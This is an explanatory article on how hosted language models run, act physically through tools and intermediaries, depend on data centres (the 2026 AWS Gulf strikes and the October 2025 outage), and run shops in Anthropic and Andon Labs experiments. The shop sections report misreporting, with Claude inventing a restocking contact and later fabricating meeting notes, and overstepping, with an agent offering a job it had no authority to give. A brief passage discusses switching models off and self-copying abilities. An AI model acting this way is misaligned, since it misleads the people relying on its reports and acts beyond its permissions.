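# How AI models depend on digital infrastructure, and whether a deployed model can act in the physical world

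## How a hosted model runs and how its output becomes a physical act

A large language model, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind chat services such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large file of numbers. Training sets these numbers, which are called weights or parameters. The file does nothing while it is stored on a disk. To get an answer, someone has to load the weights into the memory of suitable computers, feed in some text and run an enormous number of multiplications, a process called inference. Most large models run in data centres and people reach them over a network, which makes them hosted models. They send back data, usually text and sometimes images or sound.

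Data can still have physical consequences. Text that a model produced on a distant server has led shop staff to stock shelves and caused robots to move. How far a model can act in the physical world therefore depends on both the machines it runs on and the people or devices that turn its output into movement, though these two requirements are often confused.

### From a sentence to a moving bolt

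Suppose a tenant is at work when a courier rings at the side door of her building. The door has an electronic lock. She types a message asking the assistant on her phone to let the courier in.

The phone sends her sentence to a server, where software joins it to other text: standing instructions from the company that runs the assistant, the conversation so far, and a list of tools. Each tool is a function that the software can run. One entry might describe a function called unlock_door, which takes the name of a door and a number of seconds, and explain when to use it. A programmer wrote that entry, and somebody at the building gave the software, but not the model, a credential that the lock accepts.

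The server then splits the whole text into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, divide the next stage into prefill and decode. During prefill, the chips process all the input tokens at the same time. During decode, they produce the output one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. At each step, the chips run the newest token through the model's weights to calculate a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one. A key-value cache stores intermediate results so that the chips don't have to reprocess all the earlier text at each step. The cache grows in proportion to the combined length of the input and output.

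After a few dozen such steps, the output might read `{"name": "unlock_door", "arguments": {"door": "side", "seconds": 20}}`. This is a tool call, but it is only text until a parser, a piece of ordinary code, finds the pattern in the output and passes the name and arguments to the function. Operators choose whether to use a parser. vLLM is a widely used program for serving models. Its recipe *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, for an open model from the French company Mistral AI, starts the server with one option that allows automatic tool calls and another that names the parser for that model's format. Prem AI's *How to Self-Host Mistral Large 3*, a vendor's guide to the same model, warns that leaving out the options for Mistral's native format changes how the server splits text into tokens, with no error message, and that function calling suffers most.

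If the parser finds the call, the function sends a message to the lock maker's server, which relays it to the lock. A small chip in the lock checks the credential and raises the voltage on one of its pins. Up to this pin, the voltages and radio waves have mattered only for the data they encode. The pin switches a transistor, which converts the data into motion by letting battery current into a motor that draws back the bolt. The motor is an actuator, a device that turns a signal into physical change, as valves and pumps also do.

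A contact in the door frame now registers that the bolt has moved. The lock reports this to the function, which turns it into a line of text. The software adds that line to everything the model has received so far and runs the model again. This time the model outputs a sentence telling the tenant that the door is open, with no tool call. A model that runs in such a loop, with software carrying out its requests and returning the results, is an agent. If the lock had reported a stuck bolt, the next output might have been a second attempt or a message to the courier. The model's weights don't change during this process. Ma and Patterson describe them as frozen during inference, so anything the agent keeps from one step to the next is in the text, or in files and databases that its tools can reach.

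If the same door had an ordinary key lock, the tool might text a caretaker instead. The model's output could be nearly identical, but the caretaker would have to walk to the door and open it some minutes later, and he could refuse, misread the message, or call the tenant to check. The electronic lock and the caretaker are both intermediaries that carry out a physical step in response to the model's output. The electronic lock opens for any message with a valid credential, so any judgement about whether to open the door has to be made earlier, by the model or by the people who set the permissions. The caretaker can make a further judgement at the door, just before opening it.

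### What the weights need: memory and speed

Mistral AI publishes the weights of its large models, so anyone can work out roughly what hardware the tenant's request would occupy. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that the model has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active for any one token. Gerke's *Large 4* put the active count for the earlier preview version at about 49 billion. The active count is much smaller than the total because the model uses a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many alternative blocks. About 5% of the weights are used for a given token, but all of them have to be in memory because the next token may need different blocks.

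It is useful to compare a data-centre server with Jetson Thor, a computer that the American company NVIDIA sells for building into robots. The server has eight H200 accelerators, chips that NVIDIA builds for this kind of arithmetic. The memory and power figures come from NVIDIA's specifications for the H200, its page on the server and its data sheet for Thor. The server's dimensions are NVIDIA's figures for the earlier H100 version.

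| | Server with eight H200s | Jetson Thor (T5000 module) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 1,128 GB (8 × 141) | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 38.4 TB/s (8 × 4.8) | 0.273 TB/s |
| Maximum power | about 10.2 kW | 130 W |
| Size | 36 × 48 × 90 cm, up to 130 kg | 10 × 8.7 cm |

At one byte per parameter, Mistral Large 4 takes up 1,050 GB. One byte is a fair assumption because Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* recommends a one-byte format for the predecessor and states that it runs on a single server of this type. The new model also fits on one server, but leaves only 78 GB for working space and the key-value cache of every conversation in progress. An operator with many users or very long documents would want more memory. Two bytes per parameter would take 2,100 GB and require a second server. Half a byte would take 525 GB but could reduce output quality.

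The assistant that opened the side door needs at least one machine that weighs as much as two adults. The machine draws about ten kilowatts at full load. NVIDIA specifies room air between 5 and 30 °C, and fans push about 1,100 cubic feet of it through the machine each minute. The H100 version has six power supplies and will not start with fewer than three. A commercial provider runs many such servers, usually in more than one building, so the service can continue if one is lost.

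Speed follows from a simple rule, which Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, apply to each operation in a model. The time an operation takes is the larger of two quotients:

time = max( calculations ÷ calculations per second, bytes to read ÷ bytes per second )

In decode, the second quotient is much larger than the first. Each token requires roughly two calculations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, or about 104 billion for Mistral Large 4. NVIDIA's headline speed for the eight-chip server is 32 thousand trillion low-precision calculations per second, so the arithmetic takes around 3 microseconds. Reading 52 GB of active weights at 38.4 TB/s takes 1,350 microseconds, so the chips spend nearly all their time waiting for memory. Ma and Patterson note that this imbalance grew between 2012 and 2022, as the arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's chips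 rose 80-fold and their memory bandwidth only 17-fold.

The ceiling for one request is therefore the bandwidth divided by the active bytes:

38,400 GB/s ÷ 52 GB ≈ 740 tokens per second

With the preview's 49 billion active parameters, the ceiling would be about 780, a difference that hardly matters here. Real servers stay below the ceiling, probably well below it, because the calculation leaves out the key-value cache, which the chips also have to read, and assumes that eight chips can work on one token without waiting for each other. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the physical limits on decode speed, treats synchronisation between chips as a separate limit, alongside memory bandwidth, memory capacity and computing power.

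There are also ways around this ceiling. A server can handle many requests together, so that one reading of the weights serves several users. This raises the server's total output but doesn't make any single answer faster. Speculative decoding does speed up single answers, by having a small model draft several tokens that the large model checks in one pass. Some makers change the hardware. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) describes how Cerebras builds a chip the size of a silicon wafer so that the weights can be stored right beside the circuits that use them.

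Mistral Large 4 is eight times too big for the 128 GB of memory in Thor, the robot's computer, and still four times too big at half a byte per parameter. If it did fit, its maximum speed would be 273 ÷ 52, or about 5 tokens per second. A 40-token tool call like the one for the door would take at least 54 milliseconds on the server and nearly 8 seconds on Thor.

Smaller models run quite well on Thor. One with 8 billion parameters at a byte each occupies 8 GB and can generate at most 34 tokens per second for a single request. *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) lists 150.8 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, in a test that allowed eight requests at a time. That is about 19 tokens per second for each request, which is below the ceiling. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 reached 12.64 tokens per second in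 total. These are the manufacturer's own measurements, but they are consistent with the arithmetic.

### Digital and embodied systems

A purely digital system, such as the tenant's assistant, takes in and produces only data, so it needs an intermediary to have any physical effect. An embodied system includes sensors and actuators and controls them as it runs, as a robot does when it uses a camera to track its gripper closing on a handle.

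Both definitions apply to systems, so they shouldn't be used to sort models. The Llama models that Maheshwari ran on Thor are ordinary language models, and the same files run on servers behind chat windows. If one is installed on a robot's computer, connected to the cameras and given tools that steer the motors, it becomes part of an embodied system without any change to its weights. Robot makers also reuse language models as components. According to Jiang and colleagues, π0, a well-known robot model, has about 2.7 billion parameters, 2 billion of which are a language model from Google's Gemma family. The rest consists of a part that processes images and a part that generates movements.

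Where the weights run doesn't settle the matter either. Jiang and colleagues describe published robotics work in which the model runs on the robot itself, on a nearby server, or in the cloud. A robot whose movements are computed in a data centre is both embodied and hosted. Its body may be hundreds of kilometres from the data centre, and it depends on the power supply and network there just as the tenant's assistant does.

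A model can act in the physical world only if somebody connects it to a device, and its training affects how well it then acts. π0 has learned to produce joint angles and a chat model has not, so a chat model steering a gripper through improvised tools may do badly. But however good π0 is, it moves nothing when it runs in a data centre on recorded video, and even a mediocre model can open a door if it has the credential for the lock. Size also narrows the options in practice, because the largest models can't run on a robot's own computer, as the arithmetic above shows. Mistral AI sells models on both sides of this limit. In July 2026 it introduced Robostral Navigate, an 8-billion-parameter navigation model for robots, which is less than a hundredth of the size of Mistral Large 4.

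The electronic lock is harder to classify. It has a motor and a contact that senses the bolt, so one could treat the assistant and the lock as a single embodied system. Any classification has to draw the system's boundary somewhere, and a workable test is whether the model's output steers the movement while it is happening. The assistant sends one command, the lock's own chip runs the motor, and the assistant receives the result afterwards. By this test, the lock is an intermediary and the assistant remains purely digital. The assistant would no longer count as purely digital if the model received the bolt's position many times a second and set the motor current each time.

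### Closed loops and the cost of delay

The test in the last paragraph uses an idea from control engineering. Control is closed-loop when the measured result of each action affects the next one, as with a thermostat, and open-loop when the commands don't depend on results, as with a heater on a timer.

The side door uses two closed loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, the lock's chip runs the motor until the contact registers that the bolt is in position, then cuts the current. This takes a fraction of a second and involves no AI. In the outer loop, the agent receives the lock's report as text, and the model's next output depends on it. If the lock had no contact and the function returned only "command sent", the agent would be working open-loop and might tell the tenant that the door was open when the courier was still locked out.

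How quickly a loop has to run depends on what it controls. With the bolt, a delay of two seconds bothers nobody. Suppose that the building has instead a humanoid robot, which must walk down the corridor and turn the handle. A standing robot is unstable, and a rough calculation shows how unstable. Treat it as a stiff rod that pivots at the feet, with its centre of mass at height h. A small lean θ₀, starting from rest and left uncorrected, grows as

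θ(t) = θ₀ · cosh(t/τ), where τ = √(h/g)

and g is the acceleration of gravity. For h = 1 metre, τ is about 0.32 seconds. After a tenth of a second the lean is only 5% larger. After one second it is more than eleven times larger, so that one degree has become eleven. Before two seconds are up the robot is on the floor.

A hosted model needs at least 54 milliseconds to write the 40-token tool call on the eight-chip server. Many current models also write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and a thousand tokens of reasoning raise the minimum to 1.4 seconds, not counting prefill, the network and any queue at the server. This delay between input and response, called latency, makes a large hosted model too slow to keep a robot upright by adjusting its ankles at each wobble.

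Engineers deal with this by splitting the work into layers. Maheshwari describes four for a typical humanoid robot. The lowest connects the software to the sensors and motors. The second controls movement in real time, and he calls minimising latency there "absolutely critical". The third handles perception and planning, and can take slightly longer. The top layer handles high-level reasoning, such as working out that letting the courier in means going to the side door, and can take longer still. A large language model fits in the top layer, which can run in a data centre. A small, fast program on the robot controls balance and keeps working even if the top layer has not responded.

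Between these extremes are vision-language-action (VLA) models, such as π0, which turn camera images and an instruction into movement commands. Jiang and colleagues regard ten answers per second as acceptable for these models and a hundred as high performance. They chose these thresholds by comparison with cameras, which deliver 24 to 60 frames per second, rather than from the physics of any particular task. Still, at ten answers per second, the toppling robot's lean would grow by only about 5% between answers.

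Latency measurements on Thor range widely. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) reports medians of 119 milliseconds for GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's robot model; 405 milliseconds for π0.5, a successor to π0; and 6.3 seconds for VLA-0. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) reports 127 milliseconds for π0.5 on the same kind of board. Differences in software and settings probably account for most of the gap between the two π0.5 figures. The gap is a reason not to rely on any single latency figure, including these.

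Most VLA models can tolerate such delays because each answer contains a sequence of movements, which roboticists call an action chunk. *VLA-HWBench* compares its timings with LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms in which each action takes 50 milliseconds. π0.5 produces 50 actions per answer, enough for 2.5 seconds of movement, and computes them in 405 milliseconds, or about 8 milliseconds per action, so it easily keeps up. VLA-0 needs 787 milliseconds per action, which is far too slow. While the arm carries out a chunk, the model's part of the control is open-loop, meaning that the arm follows a plan made from pictures that are getting older. If someone moves the cup in the meantime, the arm will reach for where the cup was. Jiang and colleagues note that executing more of each chunk makes motion smoother and requires fewer calls to the model, but slows reactions.

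A robot that must react quickly should often carry its own computer, but the network is not always the main source of delay. Three camera images of the size π0 uses total about 0.45 megabytes uncompressed. They would arrive in under 4 milliseconds over the wired connection that Jiang and colleagues use as an example, which carries one gigabit per second with a base delay of 0.1 milliseconds. The same paper cites a measured time of 36.8 milliseconds for π0 with three cameras on a good desktop graphics card. The total is about 41 milliseconds, faster than either measurement of π0.5 on Thor, though the comparison is loose because the two models are not identical. A walking robot also can't trail a cable, and a wireless link adds delay and sometimes drops out. When it does, a better remote computer doesn't help.

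Latency keeps large hosted models from controlling balance or fast manipulation, but many physical processes are much slower. The stock on a shop's shelves changes over days, and a batch of cells in a laboratory may need hours before there is anything to measure. A hosted model that takes ten seconds, or even ten minutes, to answer is fast enough to control processes like these.

### Routes to a physical effect

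A tool call can lead to a physical event by several documented routes. Employees can do the physical work, as when staff did the lifting and stocking in small shops run by Anthropic's model Claude. A model can also hire a stranger through an online marketplace that accepts software as a customer. A laboratory whose machines already handle liquids and samples on command can take instructions from a model without a person at each step, as one did with OpenAI's GPT-5. Another route is operational technology, the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. The machinery is already in place, so an attacker needs only access. The last route is through robots and self-driving cars, some of which take orders from a general-purpose model outside the machine, while others have a model on board.

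These cases are easy to overrate or underrate from a headline, but four facts are usually enough to judge them. The first is which choices the model made and which ones people had already made for it. In the story of the side door, the model chose the function, the door and the number of seconds. Other people had chosen and installed the lock and obtained the credential, and without that preparation the model's output would have been only a line of text. The second fact is who or what performed the physical step, and whether they could have refused. The third is what information came back, if any, such as a sensor report, a photograph or a person's word. The fourth is what stopped the attempt or limited its effects, such as a locked account, a suspicious employee, a slow model or a jammed part.

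## Data centres under attack: the drone strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf

All of these routes require a running model, and a hosted model runs in a data centre. In March 2026, after the United States and Israel had begun attacking Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the division of Amazon that rents out computing and storage over the internet. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE, threatened data centers* says this may have been the first time anyone had targeted data centres in a war. The strikes cut off bank records and business software. Hosted models run in the same kind of building, so the damage is useful evidence about what a model loses when its site goes down.

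### From the first strike to the September write-off

The first strike came at about 4:30 pm local time on Sunday 1 March. About twenty minutes later, AWS reported errors in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in its public status log, and soon attributed them to a local power problem. Five hours after the strike, it added that objects had hit a data centre and started a fire. Firefighters had shut off the power, including the generators, and Amazon was waiting for permission to turn it back on.

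The next morning, AWS posted reports within three minutes of each other on two more sites, one in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Both had lost power. Early on 3 March, Gulf time, AWS said drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and another drone had struck close to a facility in Bahrain. The strikes had damaged buildings and power supplies, and water used to fight the fires had caused further damage at some sites.

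By then customers could not start new servers anywhere in Amazon's UAE region, and the region's main storage and database services were returning errors. *Iran struck AWS facilities* lists banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery among the services that the attacks disrupted. Engineers restored some functions by changing software. By 3 March customers could store new files in the UAE and read them back, but AWS wrote that full access to older files depended on restoring the damaged infrastructure.

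Amazon's Bahrain region failed in stages, first losing one availability zone, Amazon's term for a group of one or more data centres that should fail separately from the others. Kong, a software company with customers there, recorded rising error rates on 23 March in its incident log, *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). BTW Media's *AWS Bahrain Cloud Disrupted After Drone Activity* relays a Reuters report about this further disruption, which became public on 24 March. Amazon blamed drone activity in the area but did not say whether a drone had hit the facility. Its own statement, *AWS Bahrain Region disrupted by ongoing conflict*, does not say either. By 2 April Kong had an outage with no end date. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, which carries a Reuters report, says a second zone failed in April and took the whole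 region offline.

On 15 September AWS gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in the first UAE zone to burn. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reports Amazon's statement that most customers had moved before the losses became permanent. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* adds that cruise missiles struck the Bahrain site months after the first drones. Neither Markovic nor The Times of Israel mentions such a strike, so it is best treated as unconfirmed.

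It is much less clear whether any AI service failed. AWS lists about 140 services as affected by the UAE damage, including Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to hosted models from several companies, and Amazon SageMaker, which customers use to train and run their own. Both have the same status code as the storage and database services, but the log doesn't define the code or describe what went wrong with Bedrock or SageMaker, so the listing doesn't establish that any particular model became unavailable. The US military runs the unclassified version of Claude on AWS, and *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE, threatened data centers* notes that the military did not disclose whether the attacks had affected its operations.

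### Why two lost zones are much worse than one

WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes how Amazon groups its sites into 39 regions around the world, each with at least three availability zones. The zones in a region are within 100 kilometres of each other and have fast network links between them. They are far enough apart that a fire or a burst pipe should affect only one, and close enough for software to keep copies of the same data up to date in all of them. When a zone fails, its work moves to the others, a process called failover.

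On 1 March, Amazon's storage service, S3, continued to operate normally after the first UAE zone lost power, because Amazon had designed it to withstand the total loss of one zone. When the second zone failed the next morning, requests to store and retrieve data began failing at a high rate, although the third zone still had power.

Part of the reason is capacity. Suppose three equal zones split the load evenly. If one fails, the other two must each carry 1.5 times their usual load, so each can normally run at no more than 67% of its capacity. If two fail, the last zone must carry three times its usual load, so the limit is 33%. An operator therefore has to buy 1.5 times the capacity it needs to survive the loss of one zone, and 3 times to survive the loss of two, which few customers would pay for. Even with one zone down, AWS warned of longer waits for new servers because demand had shifted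 to the other two.

Losing two zones can also stop a database from accepting changes, even if the copy in the third zone is intact. Many distributed databases keep a copy in each of three zones and accept a change only when two of the three confirm it. This rule prevents a broken network link from leaving two groups of machines with contradictory records. If one zone fails, the remaining two can still confirm each other's changes. It is unclear from AWS's log whether its own services follow exactly this rule, but the failures fit the pattern it would produce.

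The design also assumes that zones fail independently. If each zone is down 0.1% of the time, which is just under nine hours a year, and the failures have nothing to do with each other, then two or more are down together for about

3 × 0.001² = 0.000003

of the time, or a minute and a half per year. That is a reasonable basis for planning against transformer faults. It is no basis at all for planning against an attacker, who may pick the second building precisely because it belongs to the same company as the first. In the Gulf, the second and third sites failed within 18 hours of the first.

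Protecting against this requires another region, preferably one outside the war. AWS told its UAE customers to recover from remote backups, ideally in Europe. A distant region adds network delay, and some customers are legally required to keep data in a particular country. The delay would hardly matter to the tenant in the last section, whose side door would open perhaps a tenth of a second later. But failover works only if the operator has already put copies in the other region. MongoDB, a database company, told its customers that there were no recovery options for data held only in Bahrain.

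### What a data centre needs

The eight-chip server that can hold Mistral Large 4 draws about ten kilowatts at full load, and large AI sites hold tens of thousands of comparable machines. According to Tom's Hardware, the UAE has been planning a 5-gigawatt complex, and OpenAI was expected to take one gigawatt of it. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor and would run about 98,000 of these servers if none of the power went to cooling. OpenAI had still not signed a lease by September 2026. The Times of Israel reports that the UAE is now revising plans for a major AI data-centre project, with options that include spreading the facilities out and building underground.

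Amazon equips its sites with backup electricity, which mainly protects against a failure of the public supply. It didn't help when the fire brigade switched off the generators as well. A fire can therefore shut down a whole data centre even if it never reaches most of the servers.

Nearly all the power that goes into a server comes out as heat. The fans in the eight-chip server push through about half a cubic metre of air per second. To carry away 10.2 kilowatts, that air has to warm by

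10,200 W ÷ (1.2 kg/m³ × 1,005 J/kg·K × 0.52 m³/s) ≈ 16 °C

Air that enters the machine at 20 °C leaves at about 36 °C, which is above the 30 °C limit for incoming air. If the chillers fail and the same air recirculates, the servers have to slow down or stop, perhaps within minutes, which leaves the site nearly as useless as if it had lost power.

A deployed model also needs working network links and people. Amazon's staff had to inspect damaged buildings in a war zone, agree each step with local authorities, and replace ruined equipment. Recovery took much longer than AWS first expected. On 1 March it expected to restore connections at the first UAE site in several hours. The next day it expected recovery of the two damaged UAE zones to take at least a day. On 30 April it expected the return to normal operations in the region to take several months, and in September it wrote off the data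 in the first zone. WTOP News points out that guards, fences and cameras are there to keep out intruders and can't stop a missile.

### A fault in software: Northern Virginia, October 2025

Less than five months before the strikes, Amazon had an outage without any damage to its buildings. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* attributes it to a timing error between copies of the same program.

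Customers use the DynamoDB database directly, and many of Amazon's own services depend on it. Other computers find it through the domain name system (DNS), a directory that turns names into the numerical addresses of machines. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the machines that should handle DynamoDB requests in the region. A second program, the Enactor, enters the plan in the directory. Amazon runs an Enactor in each of three zones so that updates continue if one fails.

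On the night of 19 October, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main entry, a second Enactor had installed a much newer plan and the check was out of date. The slow Enactor overwrote the new plan with its old one. The second Enactor, which had begun deleting old plans, then deleted this one as obsolete, leaving the directory with no addresses for DynamoDB in the region. The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could correct, so engineers had to repair them by hand.

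Engineers identified the source within an hour and restored the addresses after two hours and 37 minutes, but complete recovery took more than 14 hours. Rented servers that were already running kept working, but new ones could not start, because the system that manages Amazon's physical machines uses DynamoDB to renew a lease on each machine every few minutes. By the time the database came back, many leases had lapsed. The system tried to renew them, but the attempts timed out before it could finish, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. Engineers eventually ended the cycle by limiting new requests and restarting some of the machines.

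An operator with a model already loaded on running servers could probably have kept it going through the disruption, as long as no other part of the service needed DynamoDB. The operator could not have added servers when demand rose.

The fault also affected customers in other regions. Redshift, Amazon's service for analysing large data sets, looked up users' groups through a service in Northern Virginia, so for about an hour and a half customers in every region could not run queries with one common type of login. Some customers outside Northern Virginia also had trouble signing in to Amazon's control panel. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the outage crippled the messaging service Signal for hours.

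A fire damages whatever is near it, so 100 kilometres of distance is a good defence. Distance didn't help in October because every zone in the region relied on the same directory entry. Running several Enactors even helped to cause the fault, which required two of them. Physical damage also has some effects at a distance. After the first strike in the UAE, customers in the intact zones got errors when they tried to assign network addresses to their servers, until engineers changed the configuration. But those effects stayed mostly within the region, while the October fault reached customers in every region.

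Physical damage is harder to repair than a fault like the one in October, which Amazon had almost entirely fixed within 15 hours. More than six months after the strikes, part of its Gulf infrastructure was still out of service and some of the data was permanently lost.

### Losing an instance, a service or the weights

Closing one data centre stops every instance of a model running there. It stops the service only if the operator has nowhere else to run the model, and it almost never destroys the weights.

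A running instance is a copy of the weights loaded into memory and working on requests. If the power fails, the instance stops and the key-value cache of every conversation is lost. But another server can load the same weights and recompute the cache from the text of the conversation. If firefighters had cut the power while the tenant's assistant was dealing with the side door, a server in another region could have taken the saved text, run prefill again and continued. If the text existed only at the burning site, or the last line had not yet been saved, the new instance would have no record of whether the old one had already unlocked the door, and might unlock it again for someone else.

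For users, the service is working if they can get an answer. To keep it running, the operator needs the weights on suitable servers in another region, enough spare capacity there, and a way to redirect requests. Most of Amazon's Gulf customers did something similar with their own software, though some had to rebuild from backups after the failure. The service can also fail while the model is working properly. If the lock maker's server had been in Bahrain and the model in Frankfurt, the door would have stayed shut even if the model had produced a correct tool call. An agent that acts in the physical world depends on every computer between the model and the actuator, and different companies usually run them.

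The weights are harder to destroy, because an attack would have to destroy every copy. The 1,050 gigabytes of Mistral Large 4 fit on one 2-terabyte disk, and a connection that carries ten gigabits per second can transfer them in 14 minutes. Training such a model is so expensive that a company would be foolish to keep the file in only one place. Still, some of Amazon's customers did lose data they had stored in only one place, and weights are no better protected than other data. A small firm that had trained a model in Bahrain and stored it only there would have lost the weights along with everything else it kept there.

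A company that keeps a model's weights private knows, at least in principle, everywhere they are stored. If it shuts down those servers and deletes those files, the model is gone unless somebody has stolen a copy. Mistral AI can't do this with the large models whose weights it has published, because anyone who has downloaded them can still run them. The argument that people can simply switch AI off is therefore stronger for a private model on a few known sites than for a public one with an unknown number of copies.

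Even a public model needs hardware, and the servers that can run the largest ones are expensive and fairly easy to spot. An 8-billion-parameter model does not need such servers, because a robot's own computer can run it.

In all these cases, it is people who copy the weights and rent the servers. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found that models are increasingly able to perform some of the separate skills they would need to copy themselves to other machines. It cautions that success in controlled tests doesn't show that they could do it in the real world.

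## Shops run by Claude, with employees doing the physical work

Shopkeeping is slow enough for a hosted model to do. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a small San Francisco firm that tests AI systems, let Claude run a shop in Anthropic's office there, in an experiment called Project Vend. A year later Andon had a store on a shopping street, and another version of Claude had chosen its staff.

### A fridge in the office

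The first shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month under the nickname Claudius. According to Anthropic, the model decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers, who were Anthropic employees. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices on the iPad and message customers on Slack, an office chat service. It needed the notes because the shop's full history was too long for it to process at once.

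The model also had an email tool for requesting physical labour and writing to wholesalers, though the tool couldn't send real email. Andon's staff came to the office to restock the fridge, and Andon also played the wholesaler without telling the model. The model could look for a supplier and place an order, but Andon still had to obtain the goods and bring them in.

One employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Others then wanted cubes too, and these orders caused the steepest fall in the shop's value because the model quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It gave discount codes to people who argued for them, and gave away some items, including a cube. It announced an end to discounts but resumed them within days. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, the model replied that it would keep the request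 in mind. For a while, it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. The shop lost money, and none of these causes involved moving goods.

On 31 March 2025 the model described a conversation about restocking with an invented Andon employee named Sarah. When a real Andon employee pointed out that she did not exist, the model threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't do this, and it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then wrote notes of an invented meeting with security that explained everything as an April Fool's joke, after which the claims stopped. Anthropic does not know what triggered this. The promised delivery was harmless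 because the model had no body. The invented restocking conversation could have done more damage, because a shopkeeper who relies on deliveries that nobody has arranged will run out of stock.

### New tools and a supervising agent

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The inventory system now displayed what each item had cost, and the model could compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. It still could not pay for anything itself, so a human had to check every purchase. A second agent designed and ordered T-shirts and other merchandise, and a third, called Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and set sales targets.

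Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, even as the business expanded to New York and London. After a supervising agent was added, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But the supervisor approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It ran on the same model as Claudius, the shopkeeper, and had many of the same weaknesses. Anthropic suspects that the business may have made money in spite of the supervisor, and gives more credit to a rule that Claudius must look up costs and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic kept changing the setup, so it is hard to say how much any one change contributed.

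Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives a gloomier account of seven vending machines at several companies. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon's team regularly intervened. One sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. By December, Anthropic was reporting better numbers, but the agents still needed a lot of help stocking shelves and getting out of bad deals.

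In one of those deals, after an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius began negotiating to hire that employee as its security officer at $10 an hour. The offer was well below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to employ anyone. In 2026 Andon let another agent recruit staff.

### Andon Market

Andon Market opened on 10 April 2026. Andon's founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and put $100,000 in a bank account, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a syndicated New York Times report. They gave a debit card to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and told it to make a profit. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that Luna also has email, a phone line, and access to the internet and the shop's security cameras.

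Luna chose the stock, prices, opening hours and logo, and advertised for staff. Its interviews lasted five to fifteen minutes, and it offered jobs to about half of the applicants, according to RetailWire. Luna did not volunteer that it was an AI. It hired two full-time workers, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. By late April the store had three employees, one earning $24 an hour and the others $22.

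Andon obtained the permits, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. Andon is also the legal employer of everyone in the shop, so Luna's job offers could take effect only because Andon was ready to turn them into contracts. Pay is guaranteed, so workers don't lose wages if the model makes a bad decision, and Andon's staff sort out the pay if Luna cancels a shift.

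The shop is best known for having too many candles, and getting one onto the shelf takes several people. Luna picks the candle, orders it from a vendor and pays with the card. These steps involve only data, as did the tool call for the side door. A carrier then brings the box to the shop, where the employee who unlocked the door that morning unpacks the candle and puts it on a shelf. Luna can send instructions over Slack and ask for a photograph of the result.

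At a San Francisco shop run by an AI called Luna, a candle has no price tag, so a customer has to pick up a telephone receiver and ask Luna the price. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays the experience of a reporter from the news site SFGATE who wanted a can of Olipop soda. The reporter was not allowed to buy it from the clerk, and Luna at first mistook the brand name for "lollipop". Since every sale goes through a hosted model, an outage like Amazon's would presumably leave the shop open and staffed but unable to sell anything.

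Luna also used contractors. It found painters on Yelp, a review site for local businesses, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review. Painters already take jobs from strangers by phone, so hiring them took less preparation than hiring employees. Other agents have hired strangers through a marketplace built for software agents. An employee, though, comes back the next day with the keys and knows where things are.

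### What Luna can check

A manager who is never in the building has to rely on records, pictures and what people report. *KiranaBench* (2026) tests models in this position with a simulated neighbourhood shop. The model managing the shop can read a cash book that is always accurate, but it can't see whether the helper accepted the morning delivery or sent it back, or how the cashier treated a customer. It learns these things only from staff reports, and nothing alerts it when a report is wrong.

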